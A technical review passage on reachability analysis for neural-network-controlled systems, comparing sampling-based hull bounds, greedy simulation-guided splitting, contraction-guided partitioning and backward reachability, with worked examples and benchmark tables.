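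With a box target, the minimum of the sum also matters, and it lies at the opposite corner with its own gap. GSG would use its calls on whichever corner has the larger gap.

### Error bounds for sampled hulls

Thomas Lew, Marco Pavone and their co-authors have worked out how far a sampled hull can fall short. In *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021) take the convex hull of $M$ sampled outputs and pad it by $\epsilon$ on all sides. They assume that the map from inputs to outputs is $L$-Lipschitz, so moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most $L$ times as much, and that the edge of the output set comes from the edge of the input set.

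Their argument covers the edge of the input set with $D$ balls of radius $\epsilon/(2L)$. If every ball contains a sample, each point on the edge has a sample within $\epsilon/L$, so each extreme output has a sampled output within $\epsilon$, and the padded hull contains the whole reachable set. If a random sample lands in any given ball with probability at least $\Lambda$, the chance that $M$ samples leave some ball empty is at most

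$$D\,(1-\Lambda)^M .$$

Both $D$ and $1/\Lambda$ grow exponentially with the number of uncertain inputs. For the sum of six inputs, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a failure probability of one in 10,000, the bound requires about $5 \times 10^{12}$ uniform samples. That is several thousand times the 720 million that typically reduce the gap to 0.1, partly because the theorem must hold for every map with the same Lipschitz constant.

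Sampling needs fewer points in two dimensions. Lew and colleagues tested their method on a linear system with two states and a ten-neuron controller taken from Everett and colleagues. With $L = 1$ and a padding of 0.02, 1,400 samples on the edge of the initial set are enough for a failure probability of at most one in 10,000. The padded hull was tighter than the bounds from closed-loop CROWN, even with 16 cells, and the difference grew over nine steps. However, its guarantee is weaker than that of an outer bound, which always holds, because it holds only with high probability and only if the Lipschitz constant is right.

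A later result explains why corners are so hard for sampling. Lew, Bonalli and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Convex Hull of the Image of a Set*, consider input sets with a smooth edge, along which a ball of radius $r$ can roll on both the inside and the outside. If the samples on the edge leave no point further than $\delta$ from a sample, and the map's derivative is itself $H$-Lipschitz, the hull is off by at most

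$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{L}{r} + H\right)\delta^2 .$$

The map must also be a submersion, which roughly means that small changes in the input can move the output in every direction. The plain Lipschitz argument gives only $L\delta$. With $L = r = 1$, $H = 0$ and a spacing of 0.01, the two limits are 0.00005 and 0.01. In a trajectory-planning problem with an uncertain mass and an uncertain constant force, Lew and colleagues needed 100 samples to guarantee an accuracy that would have taken 3,300 under the Lipschitz bound. Planning took about 0.2 seconds with 100 samples, and they estimate it would take over 25 seconds with 3,300.

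The square comes from the shape of the set's boundary. Near the highest point of a ball, moving sideways by a small distance $h$ lowers the height by only about $h^2/2$, so many inputs come close to the maximum. Near the corner of a cube, moving by $h$ along any edge lowers it by the full $h$. For smooth sets with $m$ uncertain inputs, the error shrinks like $(\log M/M)^{2/(m-1)}$. Ignoring the logarithm, reducing the error tenfold at $m = 6$ takes about 316 times as many samples for a smooth set and a million times as many at the corner of a cube.

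Partitioners almost always work with boxes, where this theorem doesn't apply. The 2021 paper suggests rounding such a set by adding a small ball around every point, which gives a smooth but slightly larger set. This is fine for an estimate that should err on the large side, but less useful for guiding GSG. Samples from the enlarged set may come from states where the system can't start, and the resulting hull then leads GSG to accept some cells too early.

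Padding the hull doesn't fix GSG's ranking on the constructed network either. The sampling gap is about 0.95 in the first output and 0.0005 in the second. A single $\epsilon$ large enough to cover the first gap also covers all 0.5 of the real looseness in the second. Each output would need its own padding, and choosing that padding well requires estimating the gap.

### Noise over 25 steps

A noisy loop has an uncertain input at every step, so its simulations sample a space of many dimensions even when the state is a single number. Consider

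$$x' = x + w, \qquad w \in [-0.1, 0.1],$$

for 25 steps, starting from $[-0.1, 0.1]$. The noise can push the state by up to 2.5 in either direction, so the true reachable set is $[-2.6, 2.6]$. Interval arithmetic gives exactly this set from one cell, because $x$ appears only once in the equation.

Simulated trajectories, or rollouts, stay far inside it. If the noise is uniform, each term has a standard deviation of 0.058, and the sum of 25 terms has a standard deviation of 0.29. The furthest of 10,000 rollouts typically reaches about 1.1, a little under four standard deviations out. Drawing more rollouts would not realistically close the gap. By the corner formula, only about one rollout in $5 \times 10^{32}$ comes within 0.1 of the limit of 2.5, because all 25 noise terms must be nearly extreme together.

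The one-cell bound overshoots the sampled hull by 1.5 on each side, entirely because of the sampling gap. Splitting the initial set can't close this gap. Even a cell shrunk to the single point 0 has a bound of $\pm2.5$ and overshoots by 1.4, so no cell passes the containment test. With a tolerance of 0.01, SG cuts the initial set into 32 equal cells, computes 63 bounds and returns $[-2.6, 2.6]$, the same bound it had after the first call. GSG would also keep splitting without improving the bound until its budget ran out.

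The samples also distort the measurement of tightness. Estimating the true set from the rollouts would give an approximation error of 136% for an exact bound.

The gap widens with the horizon because the true set grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the spread of random rollouts grows only with its square root. After 100 steps the noise can move the state by 10, but 10,000 rollouts reach only about 2.2. *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets* (Lew, Bonalli and Pavone, 2023) points out a related problem for systems in continuous time. A finer time step adds noise variables, which increases the sampling error even though the system hasn't changed. If each step of the 25-step example becomes four steps with noise of at most 0.025, the noise can still move the state by 2.5, but 10,000 rollouts reach only about 0.55.

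The gap is much smaller in a loop that contracts quickly. In $x' = 0.5x + w$ with the original noise, old disturbances fade, and the state stays within 0.2 of zero once the effect of the initial state is gone. Ten thousand rollouts reach beyond 0.17. The gap matters most for states that the controller doesn't pull back, such as a vehicle's position along a road.

There is also no correct distribution to sample from, because the model of a neural feedback loop specifies only bounds on the noise. Uniform noise is the programmer's choice, and the reachable set includes states reached by noise sequences that uniform sampling almost never produces.

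### A late step, mixed units and an obstacle inside the hull

The sampling gap also makes it worse to rank cells by the final step alone. Suppose the sampled hull misses the true set by 0.01 at the last step. However many times GSG splits, some cell contains the starting state that leads to the missed point, and that cell overshoots by at least 0.01. Suppose another cell overshoots by 0.5 at step 2 but lies inside the hull at the last step. Its score is zero, so GSG never splits it, though it would eventually do so without the gap. Ranking cells by their largest overshoot over all the steps avoids this and requires no extra propagator calls.

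Units cause another kind of error. A state vector often mixes metres, metres per second and radians, and a single distance adds or compares them as plain numbers. If cell A overshoots by 0.3 metres in position and cell B by 0.1 radians in pitch, GSG splits A first. If the programmer stores positions in kilometres, A's overshoot becomes 0.0003 and GSG splits B first, even though the physical system is the same.

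Dividing each overshoot by the width of the sampled hull, the remedy already suggested for long, thin output boxes, also makes the ranking independent of units. It happens to fix the six-input example too. The gap of 0.95 is 23% of the first output's sampled range, while the looseness of 0.5 is as large as the second output's whole range, so GSG turns to the second output straight away. But if the second output is instead $|x_2 - 0.5| + 4x_3$, its range is about nine times as wide, its relative overshoot falls to 13%, and GSG goes back to the corner. Dividing by the hull's width also works badly when a controller drives a state almost exactly to a target, because the hull becomes very thin and tiny overshoots get enormous scores.

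The third failure happens even if the hull is perfect. A network with one input $x$ in $[-1, 1]$ and outputs $(x, |x|)$ has a thin V as its reachable set. An obstacle fills the box $[-0.1, 0.1] \times [0.7, 0.9]$, between the arms of the V, and the system never comes near it. With many samples, the sampled box is almost $[-1,1] \times [0,1]$, and we assume it is exactly that.

1. IBP bounds the whole interval by $[-1,1] \times [0,2]$. This isn't inside the hull, so SG or GSG bisects it.
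2. The right half has the bound $[0,1] \times [0,1]$, and the left half has its mirror image. Both lie inside the hull, so the algorithm accepts them and stops.
3. Both bounds overlap the obstacle, and the safety check fails.

One more bisection of each half proves the system safe. The bound for $[0, 0.5]$ is $[0,0.5] \times [0,0.5]$, below the obstacle, and the bound for $[0.5, 1]$ is $[0.5,1] \times [0.5,1]$, to the right of it. More samples wouldn't help, since the hull is already correct.

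A convex-hull target would help in this example. The convex hull of the V is a triangle, and the boxes along the V's arms stick out of the triangle, so GSG would keep cutting them. This would separate the bounds from the obstacle, even though GSG doesn't use the obstacle's location.

### Sampling where the extremes are

The simplest way to reduce the gap is to run the corners of the input box as well as random points. For the sum of six inputs, this takes $2^6 = 64$ corner runs and makes the hull exact. Corners give the exact range of any output that only rises or only falls as each input increases. They miss a peak in the interior, so random samples are still necessary. The number of corners also doubles with every input, to 1,024 for ten inputs and more than a million for twenty. Randomly sampling the box's faces scales better but reduces the gap less, from 0.95 to about 0.75 at six inputs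 with 1,000 samples.

Gradient-based search finds the corners without listing them. In *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, Lew and Pavone (2020) simulate random samples and then improve them in three steps.

1. Score each sample by how far its trajectory lies from the centre of the current hull, averaged over the time steps. The score weights the state variables by the inverse covariance of the samples, which removes the effect of units.
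2. Move the sample's starting state, parameters and noise a step in the direction that raises the score, and project the result back into the allowed sets.
3. Simulate the moved samples and add their states to the hull.

On the six-input network, one step of size 1 is enough. The sum rises equally in all six inputs, so samples with a high sum move until every input reaches its limit of 1. The same step works for the noisy example because a rollout that stays positive and ends well above zero has a positive gradient in all 25 noise terms, and the projection caps each term at 0.1.

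The method needs one gradient and one more simulation per sample and step, or a few thousand network runs for 1,000 samples. Starting only from the samples that define the hull would take a small fraction of that. Lew and Pavone chose 100 samples and one gradient step for a spacecraft with 13 state variables, because further steps and samples brought diminishing returns. They also tested a learned model with four state variables over ten time steps. The sampled hull covered a shrinking share of the true set's volume over time, with or without the gradient step, though the gradient step consistently improved coverage. That experiment had no noise, so the gap can grow in noiseless systems too.

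Gradient ascent can also stop at a local peak, or not move at all where a ReLU neuron is off, and so miss the extreme, as the gradient search on the handwritten eight did. The samples it finds are still real outputs, so adding them to the hull can't make it worse.

The choice of noise distribution also matters. The table shows how far each method gets from a start at zero in the 25-step example, where the limit is 2.5.

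| Noise in each rollout | Rollouts | Furthest state |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10,000 | about 1.1 |
| Uniform | 1,000,000 | about 1.35 |
| Always +0.1 or −0.1, at random | 10,000 | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| +0.1 at every step, or −0.1 at every step | 2 | 2.5 |

The third row is the limiting case of Lew and Pavone's proposal to draw noise from a beta distribution concentrated near its two ends.

The last row uses the worst noise directly. In the scalar example the worst noise is obvious, and Lew and colleagues show how to find it for a class of nonlinear systems. They pick a direction on the unit sphere and start from the point of the initial set furthest in that direction. They then integrate the state together with a second vector, which tracks how the chosen direction changes under the dynamics. At each moment, they choose the disturbance that pushes the state furthest along the current vector. At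 every time, the convex hull of the resulting states, taken over all starting directions, equals the convex hull of the reachable set.

This replaces a search over whole noise histories with a search over a set of directions that has one dimension fewer than the state. A system with one state variable has only two directions. However, the dynamics must be continuously differentiable, which rules out ReLU controllers unless they are smoothed. The basic version also needs as many independent disturbances as states, and initial and noise sets with smooth, curved boundaries, although the paper relaxes both conditions.

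### Updating the hull while splitting

GSG computes the hull once, before it starts. Running the network at the centre of each new cell and adding the output to the hull would let the gap shrink during the search. The extra run adds roughly half to the computation per cell with IBP and much less with CROWN.

On the six-input network, the corner cell has sides of 0.25 after 12 bisections, and the sum at its centre is 5.25. Each of the next four bisections raises this sum by 0.0625, which reduces the gap to 0.5. The half with $x_1 \le 0.5$ then has the largest overshoot, so GSG splits it at the 17th bisection, which makes the second output's bound exact. GSG therefore wastes about 15 bisections rather than all of them.

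A linear propagator gives a better point to test. CROWN's upper function on a cell is largest at a corner given by the signs of its coefficients. Testing such corners takes one network run for each side of the target. For the sum of six inputs, this finds the true maximum after the first propagator call. For a real network, the chosen corner may not be the true maximiser, but it gets closer as the cell shrinks and the linear function fits better.

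Updating doesn't help with noise unless the new runs also use extreme noise, because a centre run with random noise is only another random rollout.

### Scoring a cell by what a split removes

How much of a cell's overshoot a cut would remove is more useful to know than how large the overshoot is. An algorithm can measure this reduction by computing bounds for both halves of every waiting cell in advance and comparing them with the parent's. The corner cell then scores zero, since one of its halves always has the same bound of 6, and the neglected half scores 0.5. Looking one cut ahead increases the number of propagator calls needed to reach $k$ cells from $2k-1$ to $4k-1$. With 100 calls, the algorithm can reach 25 cells instead of 50, though four are enough in the six-input example.

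The comparison has to use each cell's own bound. After the first cut across $x_1$, both halves have a bound of 1 on the second output, so splitting only one of them leaves the overall bound at 1. An algorithm that scored cuts by the change in the overall bound would give either split a score of zero. Looking only one cut ahead has a similar weakness. The first cut improves no bound, so a zero score isn't a reason to give up on a cell permanently.

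A version that takes less computation records the results of past cuts, so it needs no extra calls. If several bisections in a row don't move one side of a cell's bound, the algorithm ignores that side when it ranks the cell's descendants. This can wrongly exclude a side that is slow to improve, for example in a deep network where IBP's bounds tighten only after many cuts.

### Splitting for the specification

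To prove a particular property, the algorithm can rank cells without using the hull. It accepts each cell whose bound meets the requirement and splits the remaining cell with the largest violation. In the V-shaped example, it splits the two halves because their bounds overlap the obstacle, and finishes after three bisections and seven propagator calls.

The six-input network is just as easy. Suppose the first output must stay below 6.2 and the second below 0.8. The corner cell meets the first limit, so its gap to the samples no longer matters. The only violations are in the second output, and three bisections remove them without any simulation. In the noisy example, a limit of $\pm3$ passes at the first call.

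Splitting for the specification produces a partition suited to one requirement, so a new obstacle requires a new run. The bounds may also be very loose wherever the requirement is far away, which makes them of little use as an estimate of the reachable set. If the requirement is false, no amount of splitting can prove it, and the search continues until the budget runs out.

Simulations can end such a search, because a single rollout that breaks the requirement proves it false. Suppose the requirement on the six-input network is that the sum stays below 5.5. This is false, but 1,000 random samples reach only about 5.05, so they don't reveal the violation. Splitting by the largest violation leads to the corner cell again, and this time the cell does contain a violation. If the algorithm also runs the network at the centre of each new cell, the 17th bisection produces an input with a sum of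 5.56, which proves that the requirement fails.

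## Vehicle and double-integrator benchmarks: splitting by contraction rate instead of by samples

*Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, by Akash Harapanahalli, Saber Jafarpour and Samuel Coogan, presents a partitioner that chooses which cells to split by measuring how fast each cell's bound widens. The paper tests it on a vehicle model and the double integrator. The partitioner runs no simulations, so a missed corner or an unlikely noise sequence can't skew its splits. It also splits cells during the run, when they start to widen, whereas closed-loop GSG splits only the initial set.

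### One trajectory that bounds all the others

The propagator comes from the same group's earlier paper, *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, and handles nonlinear plants in continuous time. A box around $n$ state variables has a lower and an upper limit for each variable. The method treats these $2n$ limits as the state of a new system, the embedding system. Solving its differential equation once gives an outer bound on the reachable set at every time.

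A trajectory can leave the box only through one of its faces. The upper limit of $x_i$ therefore has to rise at least as fast as $x_i$ can rise on the face where $x_i$ equals that limit, however fast $x_i$ rises elsewhere in the box.

For the system $\dot x = x + u$ with $u = -1.5x$, suppose the initial set is $[-1,1]$. If the analysis lets $u$ take any value in its range over a box $[-a,a]$, the upper limit can rise at a rate of $2.5a$, and the box grows to $\pm12.2$ after one time unit. If it instead evaluates the control only on the face $x = a$, where $u = -1.5a$, the upper limit falls at a rate of $0.5a$ and the box shrinks to $\pm0.61$, which is the exact reachable set up to rounding.

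For a network, the method runs CROWN once on the whole box and evaluates the two resulting linear bounds on each face. In a test on the model car, this gave much smaller boxes than using the control's full range and took about the same time. A variant that runs CROWN separately for every face is provably at least as tight for ReLU networks, but its boxes were about the same size and it was much slower.

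On linear plants, the best version of the embedding gives essentially the same bounds as closed-loop CROWN. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, extended the embedding to nonlinear plants by combining bounds on the plant's derivatives with CROWN's slopes. On the car, the extended version's bounds were tighter over short horizons but got worse over longer ones, as the derivative bounds loosened. Using a simpler embedding and no simulations, they also proved a five-second cruise-control property close to the one for which Xiang and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations per update.

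### What it costs to merge the cells

The earlier paper's method merges its cells into one box at every step and splits that box again. In the scalar loop, this took hundreds of times less computation than splitting once at the start, but each merge discards any relationship between the state variables.

The double integrator with the control switched off shows the loss from merging. Position changes by $p' = p + v$ and velocity stays constant. Starting from the square $[-1,1]^2$, the reachable set after each step is a slanted parallelogram of area 4. Merging after every step gives the box $[-5,5]\times[-1,1]$ after four steps, with area 20. The fifth step preserves area, so even an infinitely fine grid returns a set of area 20, five times too large. The range of each variable is still exact, so an analysis that only needs the largest position loses nothing by merging. An analysis that must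 show the system avoids an obstacle at high position and low velocity may fail.

The contraction-guided algorithm keeps its cells separate to the end of the horizon, so the number of cells can only grow, up to a limit the user sets.

### Splitting a cell when its bound widens

The algorithm handles each cell as follows, once per control interval (the time between two updates of the control).

1. Integrate the embedding system over a fraction $\gamma$ of the interval, such as a tenth.
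2. Divide the width of the new box by the width of the old one. Call this ratio $C$. If it is below 1, the bound is contracting.
3. Estimate the width at the end of the interval as $C^{1/\gamma}$ times the starting width.
4. If the estimate exceeds the tolerance $\varepsilon$ and the cell is not yet at the maximum depth, go back to the start of the interval, halve the cell along every axis and repeat from step 1 for each of the $2^n$ pieces.
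5. Otherwise integrate to the end of the interval and keep the resulting box for the next one.

The width here is the largest ratio of a side's length to its tolerance. The user can therefore set one tolerance in metres and another in radians, or ignore a variable by giving it an infinite tolerance. But a split cuts every axis, including those of ignored variables.

Suppose a cell is 0.15 wide, the tolerance is 0.2, and the width grows by 5% in the first tenth of the interval. The estimate for the whole interval is $0.15 \times 1.05^{10} = 0.244$, so the algorithm splits the cell. The formula assumes exponential growth. When the controller holds its output constant, growth can be closer to linear, which would give 0.225 here. A bad estimate causes an unnecessary split or leaves a cell too wide, but neither affects soundness.

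Holding the control constant between updates raises a separate soundness problem. The argument about faces assumes that a state on a face receives the control computed for that face, but with a held control, a state can reach the face under a control computed elsewhere. For example, if $\dot x = u$ with $u = 2 - 2|x|$, updated once per second, and the initial set is $[-1,1]$, the network outputs 0 at both ends, so the face rule with exact network bounds keeps the box at $[-1,1]$. However, a state that starts at 0 receives $u = 2$ for the whole second and ends at 2, outside the box.

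The printed formula for held controls has this gap because it evaluates the network on faces of the box at the update time. Using the control's range over the whole box, as the paper's general method does, closes the gap but gives looser bounds. In the example, the error appears only when the hold exceeds half a second, so it may never occur with short holds or gentle controllers. The double-integrator results use a different formula that doesn't have this problem.

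### Network cells and integration cells

The two linear functions with which CROWN bounds the network over a box also bound it over any smaller box inside. The algorithm therefore runs CROWN only on cells down to a depth $D_N$, but keeps splitting down to a greater depth $D_p$. Cells below $D_N$ reuse the functions of the larger cell that contains them, so each needs only its own integration, with the control bounds evaluated on its own faces. After integrating the smaller cells over an interval, the algorithm draws a box around them and runs CROWN on that box for the next interval. This merging loosens only the network bounds, because each small cell continues from its own box.

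The time saved depends on how long a CROWN call takes compared with an integration. On the double integrator, integration is one small matrix calculation. Increasing a uniform partition from 16 to 4,096 cells, while keeping 16 network cells, raised the running time from 0.259 to 1.466 seconds and cut the area of the final set from 0.15 to 0.009. Over five steps, this implies about 0.06 milliseconds per integration and 3.2 milliseconds per CROWN call.

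On the car, integration takes 25 small time steps per control interval and CROWN is relatively fast. The same calculation gives about 1.3 milliseconds per integration and 2.0 per CROWN call, so an integration cell takes only about 60% less time than a network cell.

Reused functions also keep their original looseness. For the controller $u = -\max(0,x)$ on $[-1,1]$, CROWN's lower function is $-(x+1)/2$. On the cell $[0, 0.1]$ this allows $u$ as low as $-0.55$, although the true minimum is $-0.1$. The gap of 0.5 at $x = 0$ remains however finely the cell is cut, until CROWN is run again on a smaller box.

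### The accuracy guarantee

Let $d(t)$ be the largest distance between a limit of the box and the matching coordinate of a real trajectory inside it. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning* proves that

$$d(t) \;\le\; e^{ct}\, d(0) \;+\; \frac{e^{ct}-1}{c}\,\bigl(\ell_u\,\delta_N + \ell_w\,\delta_w\bigr).$$

Here $\delta_N$ is the largest error in the network bounds, $\delta_w$ measures the uncertainty in the disturbance, and $\ell_u$ and $\ell_w$ measure how strongly the control and the disturbance move the state. The constant $c$ is the worst contraction rate of the embedding system over all states the boxes cover. If $c$ is negative, the effect of the initial width decays to zero over time.

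Integration cells reduce $d(0)$, and network cells also reduce $\delta_N$. Splitting does not reduce the disturbance term, as in the noisy 25-step example. Smaller cells can also lower $c$, because each covers fewer states.

The proof assumes that the controller updates continuously, although both benchmarks hold the control between updates. The constants are also hard to compute. A second theorem gives the limit $c \le c_{\text{open}} + \ell_u \mathrm{Lip}$, where $c_{\text{open}}$ is the rate of the plant without its controller and $\mathrm{Lip}$ is the Lipschitz constant of the network bounds. The second term is never negative, so even a stabilising controller cannot lower this limit. For $\dot x = x + u$ with $u = -1.5x$, the limit is 2.5, whereas the face rule produces a box that shrinks at a rate of 0.5. The guarantee shows which quantities splitting improves, but it doesn't prove that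 adaptive splitting beats a grid.

### The car

The car's state consists of two position coordinates, heading and speed. Its controller has two hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons, updates every 0.25 seconds, and was trained to imitate a model predictive controller that drives to the origin around a circular obstacle. The initial set is 0.2 wide in each position coordinate and 0.02 wide in both heading and speed, and the horizon is 1.25 seconds, or five updates. All runs below allow up to 256 cells, and volumes are for the box around the final set.

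| Partition | Position tolerance | Network cells, at most | Time (s) | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | None | 16 | 1.851 | 1.988 |
| Contraction-guided | 0.2 | 16 | 1.583 | 1.689 |
| Contraction-guided | 0.25 | 16 | 1.243 | 1.846 |
| Uniform | None | 256 | 4.274 | 0.803 |
| Contraction-guided | 0.2 | 256 | 3.332 | 0.787 |
| Contraction-guided | 0.25 | 256 | 2.636 | 0.986 |

With a tolerance of 0.2, the guided version took 14% less time with 16 network cells and 22% less with 256, and its volume was 15% and 2% smaller, respectively. The gains are modest partly because the initial set is as wide as the tolerance, so any growth triggers the first split. With a maximum depth of two, the algorithm can save time only by delaying or skipping the second round of splits.

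Even the tightest run ends with a box about 49,000 times the volume of the initial one, or roughly 15 times wider along each axis. The paper doesn't give the volume of a box around the simulated trajectories, so readers can't tell how much of this growth is real. It also doesn't compare its results with another group's method on this system.

### The double integrator, with greedy splitting as a competitor

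The double-integrator test includes GSG. The initial set is $[2.5, 3] \times [-0.25, 0.25]$, the horizon is five steps, and the controller has hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons. The error measure is the area of the computed final set, with overlaps between cells counted once. Each method ran at two settings.

| Method | Cells, at most | Network cells, at most | Time (s) | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
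| Contraction-guided | 64 | 4 | 0.079 | 0.10 |
| Contraction-guided | 4,096 | 16 | 0.833 | 0.0075 |
| Same propagator, uniform | 16 | 16 | 0.259 | 0.15 |
| Same propagator, uniform | 4,096 | 16 | 1.466 | 0.0090 |
| Closed-loop CROWN, uniform | 16 | 16 | 0.212 | 0.15 |
| Closed-loop CROWN, uniform | 256 | 256 | 3.149 | 0.010 |
| Closed-loop CROWN, GSG | 28 | 28 | 0.913 | 0.53 |
| Closed-loop CROWN, GSG | 103 | 103 | 2.164 | 0.088 |
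| ReachLipBnB | not given | not given | 0.956 | 0.54 |
| ReachLipBnB | not given | not given | 3.681 | 0.012 |

(ReachLipBnB is a branch-and-bound method that uses Lipschitz constants. The cell counts are inferences from the published settings. The paper lists 4 and 16 partitions for the uniform grid with closed-loop CROWN, but the running times fit 4 and 16 per axis. The GSG counts follow from its 55 and 205 propagator calls.)

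The paper's main claim, a 33% improvement in accuracy in a quarter of the time, comes from comparing the second row with the 256-cell grid, not with GSG. The time difference from GSG is much larger. The contraction-guided run took 0.079 seconds to reach an area of 0.10, while GSG took 2.164 seconds to reach 0.088.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of the splitting signal, because the contraction-guided method also uses integration cells, splits during the run, and comes from a different code base. A fair test would use the same propagator, the same opportunities to split and the same error measure for both rules, and neither paper includes one.

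The comparisons within each propagator are more informative. With the embedding propagator and the same depth limits, the contraction rule took 43% less time than uniform splitting and gave 17% less area. With closed-loop CROWN, GSG did worse than uniform splitting. Its 28 cells gave 3.5 times the area of a 16-cell grid and took over four times as long.

The area measure includes looseness inside the sampled box, which GSG ignores, but that probably explains little of the gap. In the test by Everett and colleagues, the box around the samples had about 1/35 of the area of the 16-cell bound. If the ratio is similar here, the sampled box has an area of about 0.004, so almost all of GSG's 0.53 lies outside it. The published numbers don't show why the greedy order did so badly.

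The size of the contraction rule's advantage is also uncertain. Jafarpour and colleagues repeated the test with the newer embedding and the same contraction-guided settings. The larger run took 1.762 seconds and gave an area of 0.0099, about twice the time and a third more area than before. It was still faster than the 256-cell grid, with nearly the same area, but it was slower and gave a larger area than the table's uniform run with the embedding propagator. The smaller run took 0.103 seconds and gave an area of 0.062, which is smaller than before.

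### When each signal is the better guide

The contraction rate measures how a bound changes between time steps, whether the cause is looseness, noise or real expansion. Overshoot instead compares the bound with an estimate of the true reachable set. In the loop $x' = 2x$, a single cell gives the exact reachable set, but its width doubles at every step, so the contraction rule splits it down to the depth limit without tightening the bound. With an accurate hull, GSG would accept the cell immediately.

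The contraction rule also splits cells in the middle of the reachable set, even though they don't affect its bounds. In the first step of the scalar loop $x' = x + u$ with $u = -0.5x$, every cell widens by the same factor, so the rule produces a uniform grid and needs 128 cells where GSG needs 14. Overshoot is therefore the better signal when the horizon is short, few inputs are uncertain and the requirement concerns the extremes of each variable.

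Over ten steps the contraction rule has the advantage instead, because almost every initial cell matters. With a width tolerance of 0.02, it needs roughly 31,000 one-cell steps, including 8,000 trial steps that it discards, while a grid on the initial set needs 57,670 for about the same accuracy. The contraction rule starts with 256 cells and ends with 8,192, so its early steps take little computation.

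Its advantage should be larger in systems where the bounds grow quickly in some regions and slowly in others. The scalar loop can't show this. It also suits obstacles inside the sampled box. On the V-shaped set of the previous section, a tolerance of 0.5 produces four cells that clear the obstacle, because the rule limits the size of every box wherever it lies. But halving every axis takes a lot of computation when there are many state variables, since one split makes 64 cells for a six-state quadrotor, compared with two for a GSG bisection.

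The user has to choose the tolerance, and the contraction rate does not show how far the final bound is from the true reachable set. Simulations can measure that gap after the run instead of guiding the splitting.

Neither signal can make up for a propagator that is too loose. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024), in *immrax*, moved the interval method to graphics processors, which compute many cells in parallel and so weaken the case for choosing cells carefully. Their toolbox doesn't bound floating-point rounding errors, so its sets are sound only up to rounding. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026), by other researchers, tested *immrax* on 128 random initial sets with a horizon of 10. The toolbox was slightly faster than the paper's new method, but in up to 95% of cases its numbers overflowed and it returned sets of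 infinite volume. Its bounds were still very loose when each initial set was split into 64 pieces.

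## Backward analysis of neural feedback loops: an error that splitting one set cannot remove

The methods described so far follow the system forward from its initial set. Backward reachability starts from a target set, such as the space an obstacle occupies, and bounds the states from which the network steers the system into it. If the initial set contains none of those states, the system is safe. Research on backward analysis also provides a clear example of an error that remains no matter how finely or cleverly an algorithm splits one particular set.

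### When the paths divide around an obstacle

In *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Everett and How (2022) trained a small network to steer a robot around an obstacle inside a square two units wide. The robot starts in a unit square centred five units to the left, and passes above or below the obstacle depending on its exact starting position. Forward analysis over nine steps took 0.5 seconds, but the safety check failed because the boxes had to cover both routes and therefore the obstacle between them. Splitting the initial set would help only if a cut fell exactly on the line where the route changes. Backward analysis took 2.35 seconds and proved the robot safe.

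Backward sets can also expose a faulty design. Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, gave a similar robot a network that outputs a speed and a heading between 0 and $2\pi$. To the right of the obstacle, the robot should head right, which means a heading near 0 just above the horizontal axis and near $2\pi$ just below it. A ReLU network is continuous, so somewhere in between it outputs $\pi$, which points the robot back at the obstacle. The backward sets stretched to the right along the axis, and simulations confirmed the flaw.

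### Getting around the inverse of a network

The true set of states that reach the target $X_T$ after $t$ steps is the backprojection set, $P_{-t} = \{x : f^t(x) \in X_T\}$. Computing it directly would mean running the network in reverse, which generally has no unique answer. A ReLU neuron that outputs 0 could have received any input less than or equal to 0, and a layer that adds two inputs gives the same output for infinitely many input pairs.

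Rober and colleagues avoid the inverse by running CROWN forward over a set that is certain to contain the answer.

1. Ignore the network and find all states from which some control within the actuator limits reaches the target. This is the backreachable set. Two linear programs per state variable give a box around it.
2. Run CROWN on that box to get its lower and upper linear functions.
3. Find the states in the box from which some control between those two functions reaches the target. Two more linear programs per variable give a box around them, which is an outer bound on the backprojection set.
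4. To go back another step, repeat with the new box as the target.

In the scalar loop $x' = x + u$ with $u = -0.5x$, the target $[0.4, 0.5]$ has the backprojection set $[0.8, 1]$. If the control can take any value in $[-1,1]$, the backreachable set is $[-0.6, 1.5]$, about ten times as wide. CROWN must therefore bound the network over many states that never reach the target.

Repeating the steps also compounds the error, which is measured, as in the forward tests, as the extra area relative to a box around simulated states. A refined version requires each state to pass through all the later sets on its way to the original target, with controls inside the network bounds at every step. On the double integrator, this cut the error of the fifth set from 21.96 to 2.74 but took 2.5 times as long.

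Unlike obstacle avoidance, which needs an outer bound, reaching a goal needs an inner bound that contains only states certain to arrive there. Everett and colleagues gave a formula for such an inner bound in 2021 and noted that splitting helps particularly when the formula returns an empty set.

### Two sets to split

An algorithm can cut the backreachable box into cells and run CROWN on each. The cells are smaller, so the network bounds for the current step are tighter.

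A backward analysis can instead split the target set, run in full for each target cell, and take the union of the results. The intermediate sets are then smaller, so the network bounds can be tighter at every step. But even a small target cell has a large backreachable set. In the scalar loop, the backreachable set of the single target point 0.45 is two units wide, because the actuator limits alone determine that width.

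Computing the backward sets requires solving $2n|S||Q|\tau$ linear programs, where $n$ is the number of state variables, $|S|$ the number of backreachable cells, $|Q|$ the number of target cells and $\tau$ the number of steps.

### Samples choose the cells, and linear programs reject them

Katz, Rober and their co-authors also developed a guided way to split the backreachable set.

1. Draw random states from the backreachable box, simulate them, and put a box $Q$ around those that reach the target.
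2. Take the cell that lies furthest from $Q$. If it contains successful samples, cut it so that they all fall on one side. Otherwise cut it in half.
3. For each new cell, use a linear program to check whether any state in it could reach the target under the network bounds. If none could, never split the cell again.
4. Return to step 2 until the number of cells reaches the budget, or until the next cell in line has no feasible states or is too small.

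Samples thus determine the order of the cells and the position of some cuts, while computed bounds only rule cells out. GSG instead ranks a cell by how far its computed bound extends beyond the samples. In backward analysis, the cell and the set being bounded lie in the same state space, so the algorithm can measure the cell's distance to $Q$ before computing its bound.

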